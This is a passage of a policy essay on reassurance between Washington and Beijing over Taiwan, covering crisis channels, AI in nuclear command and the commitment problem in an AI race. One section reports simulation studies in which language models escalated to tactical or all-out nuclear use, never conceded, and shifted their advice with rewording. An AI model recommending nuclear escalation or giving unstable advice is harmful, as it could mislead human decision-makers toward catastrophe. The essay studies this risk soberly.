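Crisis channels between the American and Chinese militaries would not connect China's forces with Taiwan's, which meet almost every day and are at least as likely to collide. Beijing and Taipei opened a hotline between their civilian agencies for cross-strait affairs at the end of 2015. China stopped answering within six months because Taiwan's new president, Tsai Ing-wen, would not endorse the 1992 Consensus. Eikenberry doubts that the conditions for talks between the Chinese and Taiwanese militaries have ever existed. Taiwan's politicians would worry about losing control of policy to their officers, and Beijing would probably demand political concessions first. For now, if a Taiwanese pilot collided with a Chinese one, the two governments would have to explain it to each other through Washington.

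## Would limits on AI in nuclear command make a Taiwan crisis safer?

If a war over Taiwan began despite the phone lines, it could turn nuclear. Limits on AI in nuclear command address that danger. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to direct and control its own weapons. The United States and China have agreed on one limit, covering the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI is more likely to affect the work that comes before that decision.

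### Five steps in nuclear command

| Step | What people do | What AI does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Watch satellites and radars for missile launches | Pick out a missile's heat from sunlight, fires and other clutter |
| Assessment | Judge whether it is an attack, whose it is and how large | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate the chance of an attack |
| Planning | Prepare targets and options for the leader | Draft options quickly and predict the damage |
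| Decision | Order a launch, or don't | Recommend an option or, in the extreme case, order the launch |
| Transmission | Carry the order to the crews, who check that it is genuine | Route messages around broken links and spot forged orders |

Congress endorsed some of these uses in the American defence act for 2025, suggesting that AI could help secure early warning and communications networks and make planning more efficient (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the legal database AGORA). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds predictive maintenance, or repairing equipment before it fails. Neither government publishes a list of what it already uses, but Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

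The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, could let a small crew in a bunker send launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. The designers considered leaving out the crew but kept it.

### One sentence from Lima

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

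The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning, assessment or planning, and it doesn't define human control. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which doesn't rule out any particular use.

Biden's October 2024 framework for AI in national security went further. It banned removing a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. That wording covers both assessment ("informing") and transmission ("executing"). But this was a rule for U.S. agencies, and Xi did not agree to it.

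Congress has been more cautious. In 2024 the House approved a ban on spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that supported the ban. The final act contained only a statement of policy, Section 1638, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

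Congress was considering a firmer rule in 2026. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office published *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, which describes a bill to prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a ban on AI in any launch decision into its draft of the next defence act. The draft did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate version had not moved beyond the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

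In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. China's account of the September 2026 summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". That statement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the 2024 sentence because it doesn't specify any decision that a person must make.

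### How a conventional war could look like a nuclear attack

Suppose China is trying to invade Taiwan, and its missiles are hitting American ships and the airbase on Guam. The United States attacks the launchers. China's Rocket Force runs both conventional and nuclear missiles, and one of them, the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead, so American planners can't always tell which launchers are nuclear. Events could then go like this:

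1. American strikes destroy several DF-26 launchers, including some with nuclear missions, and cut a communications link that nuclear units also use.
2. Chinese radars pick up a second wave of missiles, and an AI system sorts the tracks.
3. Another AI system combines the tracks, the lost launchers and the silent link. It reports an 85% chance that the United States is trying to destroy China's nuclear forces.
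4. Planning software puts an immediate launch at the top of its list, because it expects few missiles to survive if China waits.
5. A general takes the estimate and the list to Xi, who has about ten minutes before the missiles land.
6. Xi decides, and the order goes out or doesn't.

The 2024 pledge applies between steps 5 and 6, where it rules out a system that would launch based on its own estimate without Xi's approval. It does not address the errors in steps 2 to 4, so Xi could have all the control the pledge requires and still start a nuclear war because of a mistaken estimate.

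China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise would not help much in a false alarm, because leaders who believed a nuclear attack had begun would think they were retaliating. The same kind of mistake could happen in Washington, where an AI system might classify Chinese launchers leaving their bases for safety as preparing to fire.

Whether Chinese leaders would have only ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch depends more on China's missiles than on its software. For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and strike back later, which gives leaders time to find out what happened. They can still do that if they trust that enough submarines and mobile launchers will survive. But the Pentagon has reported that China is preparing part of its force to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive. Washington could also lower the danger by not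 attacking some launchers, but those launchers could then keep firing at its ships.

### What the person in the loop can see

A human who reviews a machine's assessment can improve on it only if they know something the machine got wrong or left out. Suppose a warning system runs for 10,000 nights of a war over Taiwan, and a nuclear attack is under way on 100 of them. The system detects 99 of those attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,900 nights, or 198 nights. Only 99 of its 297 alarms, or one in three, are therefore correct. An officer who sees only the alarm and always approves it doesn't change those odds.

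Suppose the officer also has a separate radar that confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. The chance of a real attack rises to about 90% if the radar confirms the alarm and falls below 3% if it doesn't. Most of this benefit disappears if the radar data has already passed through the same AI system, because the radar and the alarm will then tend to be wrong together.

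Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had such separate evidence in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radars showed nothing. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into one probability before he saw them, he would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

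People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that high-stress settings make this worse, and that Washington and Beijing should formally acknowledge the danger and build on the 2024 principle to address it. A human check can work, as it did when a senior analyst caught the false chatbot report about a Chinese cargo ship in 2026, but that analyst had time to reread the report. To help in step 5, a pledge would have to specify what the officer must be able to see, such as at least one source of evidence that no AI has processed.

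### What the American and Chinese experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed more specific limits in September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington. They wrote separate American and Chinese perspectives for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes their proposals, which concern military AI in general, not Taiwan.

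- Nuclear systems: Jiang would draw red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own.
- Cyberattacks: Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.
- Definitions: Jiang wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that they can't use identical words for different levels of automation.
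- An incident line: Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The limit on cyberattacks would help with step 1 of the scenario. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would attack each other's networks. An AI agent ordered to disrupt Chinese air defences might enter a link that also carries nuclear orders, and Beijing could not tell whether a person had sent it there. Under Sisson's rule, a person would have to approve that attack.

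But neither scholar's rule, as Reuters describes it, would stop an American commander from ordering the same attack. Chinese leaders would find the loss of the link just as alarming if a human had ordered it. The rule deals with accidents, which is worth doing, but Beijing would presumably be more afraid of attacks that Washington had ordered.

The incident line could be too slow. Jiang worries that automated attacks and responses could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, but Chinese officers may again wait for their leaders before answering. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January 2026 that this could take days. The line would then be useless for decisions that must be made in minutes, unless the leadership authorises duty officers in advance to pass on certain facts.

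Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The new channel connects economic officials, whereas Jiang wants a military line.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Generals could ask a language model for help with assessment or planning without breaking the 2024 pledge. Researchers have been testing what advice the generals might get. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that models escalated in wargames between invented nations, but those models are long out of date.

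In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at once. To imitate an accident, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

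The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through simulated accidents after it had already chosen extreme moves, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

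GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. That is worrying for a decision that must be made in ten minutes, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. There were also only 21 games, and every one had a winner, which may have rewarded aggression.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a much larger experiment, which collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight American and Chinese models. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, at between 8% and 22% of answers. The two experiments measure different things, because Payne's models faced an opponent that kept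 retaliating, and a model that answers a single question can't be drawn into an escalating conflict.

The most useful result for the assessment step is that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked such a model only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistent answers are not necessarily safe either, since the most consistent model in these scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

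The wording of the question mattered too. When the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM rose by about 4 points each, and the other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, the staff officer typing the question would probably believe that survival was at stake.

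The benchmark has no human answers for comparison and doesn't let a model ask for more information, which a good adviser would often do. All the prompts were in English, so the results may have little bearing on Chinese officers who work in Chinese. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. Both large experiments also used off-the-shelf models, and a military system with its own documents and instructions could behave differently. The experiments give good reason to test such systems before anyone relies on them, but they are weak evidence of how often one would fail in a war.

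### Can anyone check?

*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, calls for "internationally verifiable" commitments on military AI, which are probably hardest to get in nuclear command. Outside observers can't tell whether a launch system waits for a human order, and an inspector who read the code would not know whether it had been changed the next day. Neither government would allow the inspection anyway, because a rival who understood the system would also know how to disable it.

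Defenders of the pledge can argue that leaders have their own reasons to keep it. Xi has spent years tightening the party's control over the armed forces, and is unlikely to want software that could start a nuclear war without him. This argument holds for the decision to use nuclear weapons but is weaker for assessment. Each side may fear that the other's AI will help it understand a crisis faster and more clearly, and so has a reason to let its own AI do more than it admits.

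Governments could check some things without seeing each other's systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that much of this technology began in private companies, so the standards and tests for it are already partly public. The two countries could agree on which tests a system must pass before it may inform a nuclear decision, including whether it gives the same answer twice. Each would still have to take the other's word for the results. The paper also argues that an agreement could last even though AI changes quickly, because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and they do that much more slowly than companies release it.

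### A promise that costs little

The pledge is weak by the standard for costly signals because it rules out something that neither government is known to want. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some statement of this kind. Perry World House finds that governments have disavowed launch by algorithm fairly easily but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Congress also seems to prefer limits that leave military options open.

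An agreement that requires little of either side can still be useful. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the main international conference on nuclear weapons ended in May without agreement. Beijing and Washington have agreed on wording for few other nuclear subjects. Officials could use the wording they have to start discussing assessment and cyberattacks, where limits would require more of each side and reveal more about its intentions.

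### A safer war, or a less likely one?

Limits on AI in nuclear command lower the danger of escalation more than the chance of war. The earlier illustrative figure for the risk of war over Taiwan, with a working crisis channel, was 2.2% a year. If one such war in ten would turn nuclear, the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.22%. If the limits reduce that share to one in twelve, the risk of nuclear war falls to about 0.18%, but the risk of war is still 2.2%.

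Limits on AI in nuclear command might even raise the risk of war. Schelling thought that a danger neither side fully controls can deter both, and the limits could reduce that danger. In the earlier example, Beijing valued a war at −60. Suppose that figure combines a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, worth −330, with a nine-in-ten chance of conventional war, worth −30. If the limits cut the nuclear chance to one in twelve, war is worth −55, and Beijing would attack once it put the chance of Taiwan's permanent separation above 0.55 instead of 0.6.

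But a danger deters only leaders who know about it and take it into account. Xi seems unlikely to hold back from an invasion because a Chinese assessment program might misread a radar track, so fixing the program would do little to weaken deterrence. And someone who thinks a war over Taiwan is fairly likely has more reason to care about keeping it conventional, even if the limits do nothing to prevent the war.

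A stronger limit, a promise not to attack China's nuclear command by any means, with or without a human order, could affect the chance of war itself. It would address any Chinese fear that a decisive American lead in AI would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. The United States would have to give up a real military option, so Beijing might take the promise seriously, but Washington is unlikely to offer it for the same reason.

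## Can promises made during an AI race be believed?

A country far ahead in AI could break a promise about Taiwan or China's nuclear command at little risk to itself. Beijing therefore has to consider what Washington would do with a lead, as well as what it intends today. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the side making it will later gain by breaking it.

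Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed in 1995 how this problem can start a war even between governments that understand each other perfectly:

1. One state expects to become much stronger than its rival.
2. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and the rival will have to give way because its chances in a war will be worse.
3. Both would prefer a deal in which the rising state agrees not to use its new strength.
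4. Nobody can enforce that deal, and the rising state will have a reason to break it.
5. The declining state may therefore choose to fight now.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if the rising state isn't planning an attack. For Beijing to have this fear, it would only have to believe that once the United States was far ahead in AI, Taipei could declare independence and China could do nothing about it.

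Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break that promise, and everyone knew it. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't claim that it alone caused the war, since they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

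Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose war would destroy a share *d* of whatever the two states are fighting over, and the declining state's chance of winning will fall by Δ if it waits. A sufficiently patient state prefers to fight now if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, Powell's condition is met only if the chance of winning falls by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy a third, the chance has to fall by more than 50 points. The speed of the shift also matters, because the fall has to happen between one round of bargaining and the next.

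### One chance in three

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to Taiwan. Unlike in the earlier examples, 0 means that Beijing never gets the island and never fights for it. Suppose taking Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing, and fighting a war would subtract 40 whether it won or lost. Its chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and would be 0.2 after the United States gained a large lead in AI.

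Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100, would lose 40 by fighting, and has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance once the United States leads in AI. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. Attacking after the American lead would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20, so Beijing wouldn't do it. Suppose also that if Beijing waits, the remaining hope of peaceful unification is worth 30 if Washington keeps its promise not to help separate Taiwan, and 0 if Washington breaks it. If *x* is the chance that Washington keeps its promise, waiting is worth 30*x*, so Beijing attacks now if *x* is below one third.

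| Cost of war to Beijing | Value of attacking now | Beijing attacks if it gives the promise less than |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | Two chances in three |
| 40 | 10 | One chance in three |
| 45 | 5 | One chance in six |
| 50 | 0 | It waits whatever it believes |

Deterrence can therefore make up for a lack of trust. Each 5-point increase in the cost of war reduces the trust Beijing needs by one sixth. Weapons that cut Beijing's present chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4 would have the same effect as raising the cost to 50. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* similarly finds, using a formal model, that threats are useful in most disputes, but assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them.

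The result in the last row holds only if a broken promise leaves Beijing no worse off than 0. Suppose instead that losing Taiwan for good would endanger China's leaders at home, so they value that outcome at −20. If war costs 50, they would wait only if they thought the promise had more than a 40% chance of being kept. Washington would have to raise the cost of war to 70 for them to wait whether or not they trusted the promise.

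### Would an AI lead change the odds that much?

A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is a large assumption, but the example works with a much smaller fall. With the losses from war set at 40, an attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of success drops below 0.4, so a modest American advantage would be enough if Beijing were already close to attacking.

Beijing would also have to expect that advantage, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and spies could make any lead short-lived. Fearon himself argues, in later work that they cite, that countermeasures could defeat AI-driven attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

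Beijing needs less confidence in a promise if it doubts that American AI will change its odds. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that they will change. If they don't and Washington breaks its word, Beijing can still attack later for the same 10 points. Waiting is then the better choice as long as Beijing sees more than a one-in-eleven chance that Washington will keep the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar argument about promises not to use AI to threaten another country's survival. It adds that if China expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until it does.

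However, much of this doubt concerns nuclear weapons, and an invasion fleet is easier to stop than a nuclear arsenal. Better software for finding ships and directing drones could reduce China's chances in the strait without threatening its nuclear missiles. But armed forces adopt software slowly, and Eikenberry describes a military balance that has been moving towards China for decades. If Beijing expects its odds to improve to 0.6, an attack later is worth 20, and it has no reason to hurry. Washington and Taipei would then have to decide whether to trust Beijing's promises.

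A sudden invasion to forestall American advances in AI therefore seems unlikely. The danger is greater in a crisis that has begun for other reasons, when a leader who expects his position to weaken may accept risks he would otherwise refuse, as German leaders did in 1914. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

### Who can promise on America's behalf?

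Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims can change along with its power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the United States might gain a large AI lead under a president who never made the promise. Trump may also change his mind. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, lists his rapid reversals among the main obstacles, because Xi would be embarrassed if he backed an agreement and Washington then dropped it. But she also thinks Trump's hold on his party and his taste for personal deals could help him make an agreement.

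Under the Taiwan Relations Act, the president and Congress decide what weapons Taiwan gets "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". A president can delay a sale, as Trump has done, but a promise to Beijing to provide fewer weapons would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

Congress can undercut a president's bargain, as it did with South Africa. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's 2025 book on coercion, the Reagan administration tried to separate its demands over South Africa's nuclear programme from demands to end apartheid. Congress then passed broad sanctions against apartheid, with good reason, but the sanctions confirmed South African leaders' doubts that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring any relief.

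American officials also contradict one another, as they did in 2026 over why Taiwan's weapons were late. Beijing can't easily tell which of them speaks for the government, and it may plan for the most hostile statement. Assurance gets little attention even in documents that officials have time to coordinate. Pauly found that the US National Security Strategies published between 1987 and 2021 contained, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances.

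### Taipei's choices and Beijing's record

Washington can't promise how Taiwan will behave. Pauly finds that threats work better when the state making them can show that it controls potential "spoilers", others who could punish the target even after it complies. Washington and London excluded such spoilers from the 2003 talks over Libya's weapons programmes. Washington could not do the same with Taipei, which has an elected government and whose future is the subject of the dispute. If Washington showed that it controlled Taipei, it would also confirm Beijing's charge that Taiwan's leaders are American pawns.

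Taiwan's next president may also say things that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to hear. Miall (2025) notes in *Reassurance Measures in the Taiwan Strait* that the parties have no official dialogue in which to explain such remarks.

China's assurances are also hard to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an invented crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. They varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had gone back and demanded more. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, but having kept the earlier deal made its assurances more believable. This suggests that a stronger China needs a better record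 than a weaker one to be believed, though governments may judge promises differently from the ordinary citizens surveyed.

In Taiwan, the best-known part of that record is Hong Kong. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to leave Hong Kong's system unchanged for 50 years after it took over in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The authorities used it to jail many of the city's leading opposition politicians, and Britain could not stop them. Taiwan would be equally unable to stop Beijing after unification. Beijing's offer of "a high degree of autonomy" therefore also has a serious commitment problem, because Taiwan would have to give up its army before learning whether Beijing meant it.

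Chinese forces continue to operate around Taiwan. A Chinese leader may sincerely prefer peaceful unification and still want those forces ready, but Taiwanese officials, who see the ships every day, can't observe that preference.

### The five measures compared

The table lists each measure as an American promise to Beijing, although China would have to make matching promises on crisis channels and nuclear command.

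| Measure | Cost to Washington of breaking it | Would Beijing see a breach? | How fast could Washington undo it? | Whose consent does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained rhetoric | Bad press abroad, perhaps applause at home | Immediately | In one speech | The president, members of Congress and company heads, none of whom controls the others |
| Restated Taiwan policy | Lost trust, and more of it if the text is a joint one | Immediately for words, slowly for a drift in practice | In a day | The president; Congress too if it affects arms |
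| Export controls with off-ramps | Chinese retaliation, such as a halt to rare earth sales | Yes for published rules, less clearly for licences that officials quietly delay | Overnight, except for chips already delivered | Mostly the Commerce Department; several departments for blacklist removals |
| Crisis channels | Less warning and less chance to explain in the next crisis | Yes, but perhaps only when a call goes unanswered | In minutes | Both presidents and both militaries |
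| Limits on AI in nuclear command | A greater risk of its own mistaken launch | Probably not | With a software change | Both presidents and their nuclear forces; Congress for a binding law |

Washington has its own reasons to keep its promises on crisis channels and nuclear command, so Beijing can believe them without much trust. But these promises hardly affect Taiwan's status or the AI balance. Restrained rhetoric and a restated Taiwan policy address Beijing's fear more directly, but a president can drop both almost immediately. Promises on export controls are the only ones China can enforce by threatening serious material harm, as the trade truce shows.

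### Small steps in turn

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to build trust without first agreeing on a treaty. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the other has agreed to anything. It invites a response and makes a larger concession if it gets one. It keeps enough military strength throughout to answer an attack. Pauly notes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that later scholars of reassurance echoed the idea, and he too treats reassurance as a complement to deterrence.

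Stopping first and inviting rivals to follow has a mixed history. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. But when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about a year and a half.

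Freeman wants Washington and Beijing to start a "reassurance spiral", and she rates how politically difficult each possible step would be. For Washington, she thinks it would be fairly easy to restate its commitment to a peaceful resolution and make its patrols more predictable. Keeping rigorously to the one-China policy in official statements would be moderately difficult because of opposition in Congress. For Beijing, she thinks using its military hotlines would be fairly easy, but being more open about planned operations and reducing pressure short of war would be very difficult. She thinks the stronger side usually has to move first, and gives the example of the May 2025 tariff cuts, which seem to have come after the United States approached China.

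Applied to Taiwan, a first round might go like this:

1. The White House publishes the sentence saying that it does not support Taiwan independence.
2. Chinese aircraft stay on their side of the strait's centreline for a month.
3. Washington licenses some Chinese companies to rent computing power for three months.
4. Beijing gives notice of its next large exercise.

Either side could stop after any step without having lost much, which also makes each step a weak signal. Freeman replies that these steps create conditions for harder ones later. That is reasonable, but Beijing would eventually have to reduce its military pressure, and Freeman herself doubts that its exercises are open to negotiation.

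Small steps also can't solve the commitment problem if an AI lead would be decisive. Reciprocity works because each side wants the next round to go well. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't make them safer, because the one who is shot won't be alive to respond in the next round. Small steps are better suited to cases where both governments expect to keep needing each other's cooperation.

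### Writing the promise down

A law is harder to reverse than a speech. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration helped shape legislation that limited how Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. Pauly counts this as one of the ways the administration made its assurances believable, but the law did not stop the next president from leaving the deal.

A treaty might not bind a president either. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. The Taiwan Relations Act has lasted much longer, partly because Congress strongly supports it. A law reassuring Beijing would have no comparable support. Congress might accept something narrower, such as a required notice period before the government reimposes export controls it has eased.

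China could also rewrite its Anti-Secession Law, as some American specialists have asked, but its legislature has never done much to restrain the country's leaders. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi to stay in office.

Patell and Guest consider less familiar ways to bind the United States to its promises. It could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, although no deposit might be large enough to outweigh world dominance. American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave. That rule would be hard to apply to Taiwan, because it would have to specify whose sovereignty the models should respect. China would also have to verify that the United States had no secret model without the rule.

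### Slowing the shift

Fearon noted that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own new strength, because this may prevent an attack on it. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting a rival gain territory to match their own conquests. In AI, the equivalent would be an agreed pace for the most advanced models, so that neither country pulled far ahead before the other could respond.

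In the earlier example, suppose an agreed pace meant that Beijing's chance of success fell only to 0.44 over the next year, instead of to 0.2. If Washington broke its promise, an attack would still be worth 4 points to Beijing. Beijing would therefore need to see only about a 23 percent chance that Washington would keep its promise, down from 33 percent, to be willing to wait. It would also have another year of evidence about how Washington behaves. But if Beijing's chance of success kept falling, it would eventually drop below 0.4, so a slower pace mainly gives the two governments time to reach other agreements.

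Both countries would have to slow down, because if only American companies did, Washington and Taipei might come to fear a Chinese lead for the same reasons. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argues for a slowdown, which would delay a shift in power, but he also defends chip controls meant to keep the United States ahead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement would be easier to reach.

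Checking the pace of AI development would be hard because outsiders can see little of an unreleased model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post applying Fearon's theory to AI, points out that satellites can help estimate a data centre's capacity, which would make a limit on the largest training runs easier to monitor than a limit on ability. But better algorithms would gradually make the limit on training runs less useful.

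Inspections could also frighten Beijing if they showed that American models were further ahead than it had thought. Powell cites 1939 as a warning, because Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. The two governments would therefore do better to agree on inspections while they still believe the gap is small.

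## Do the measures concede too much, or too little?

A promise could be a mistake even if Beijing believed it. Some conservatives in Washington, and officials in Taipei, fear that the United States is already conceding too much to keep the peace. Other Americans think no assurance goes far enough while the United States might still fight China over Taiwan. Sceptics doubt that such gestures affect Beijing's decision at all, and some writers on AI object to the AI race itself, which the measures would make safer. Most of these critics are responding to a summit or a particular policy, not to the five measures together.

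### Stability as an end to coercion

Two weeks before Xi's visit to the White House, Andrew Harding, an analyst at the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, urged the United States to define stability as "the absence of coercive Chinese behavior" (*Xi Comes to Washington*, 2026). He thinks the rivalry is too deep for summits to change, and that if Washington holds back while China keeps up its pressure, the calm mostly benefits Beijing. He would therefore judge the relationship by what China does, and would not trade away Taiwan's weapons or the chip controls for better relations.

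His best evidence is China's conduct after the friendly Beijing summit in May. China had promised to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases picked up only in the last weeks before the next meeting. Almost immediately after the summit, it also detained Min Zin, an American researcher who had come to a conference at the Chinese government's invitation.

In an earlier paper, published by the Heritage Foundation in June, Harding explained how using arms sales as a bargaining chip could go wrong. Once Washington delays a sale for diplomatic reasons, Beijing can ask for another delay in return for a meeting, or for not restricting rare earths. It can also say that a sale violates the "constructive strategic stability" both presidents endorsed, and retaliate as the injured party. The danger is real, since Trump has held back a $14 billion package.

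Supporters of assurance can reply that Harding describes only half of a deterrent threat, because he does not say what Beijing could expect if it stopped its present pressure on Taiwan. In Schelling's terms, a demand to stop that pressure is compellence. Harding also calls Taiwan "a key node in the First Island Chain", the kind of language Glaser, Weiss and Christensen want officials to drop.

One of Harding's own examples supports the other side. He mentions a report that China's purchase of Boeing aircraft was failing because Beijing feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict. Harding finds this ironic, given how China uses such dependence against others. But if the report is right, a deal that both governments had announced was failing because Beijing did not trust what Washington would do later.

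Harding's test of conduct is compatible with assurance. Washington could restate its policy at once and withhold material concessions until Chinese ships and aircraft pulled back. In June he advised readers not to overreact to Trump's remarks about Taiwan, since years of strong policy contradicted them. If words matter that little, an official concedes little by repeating the one-China policy.

### "On the menu"

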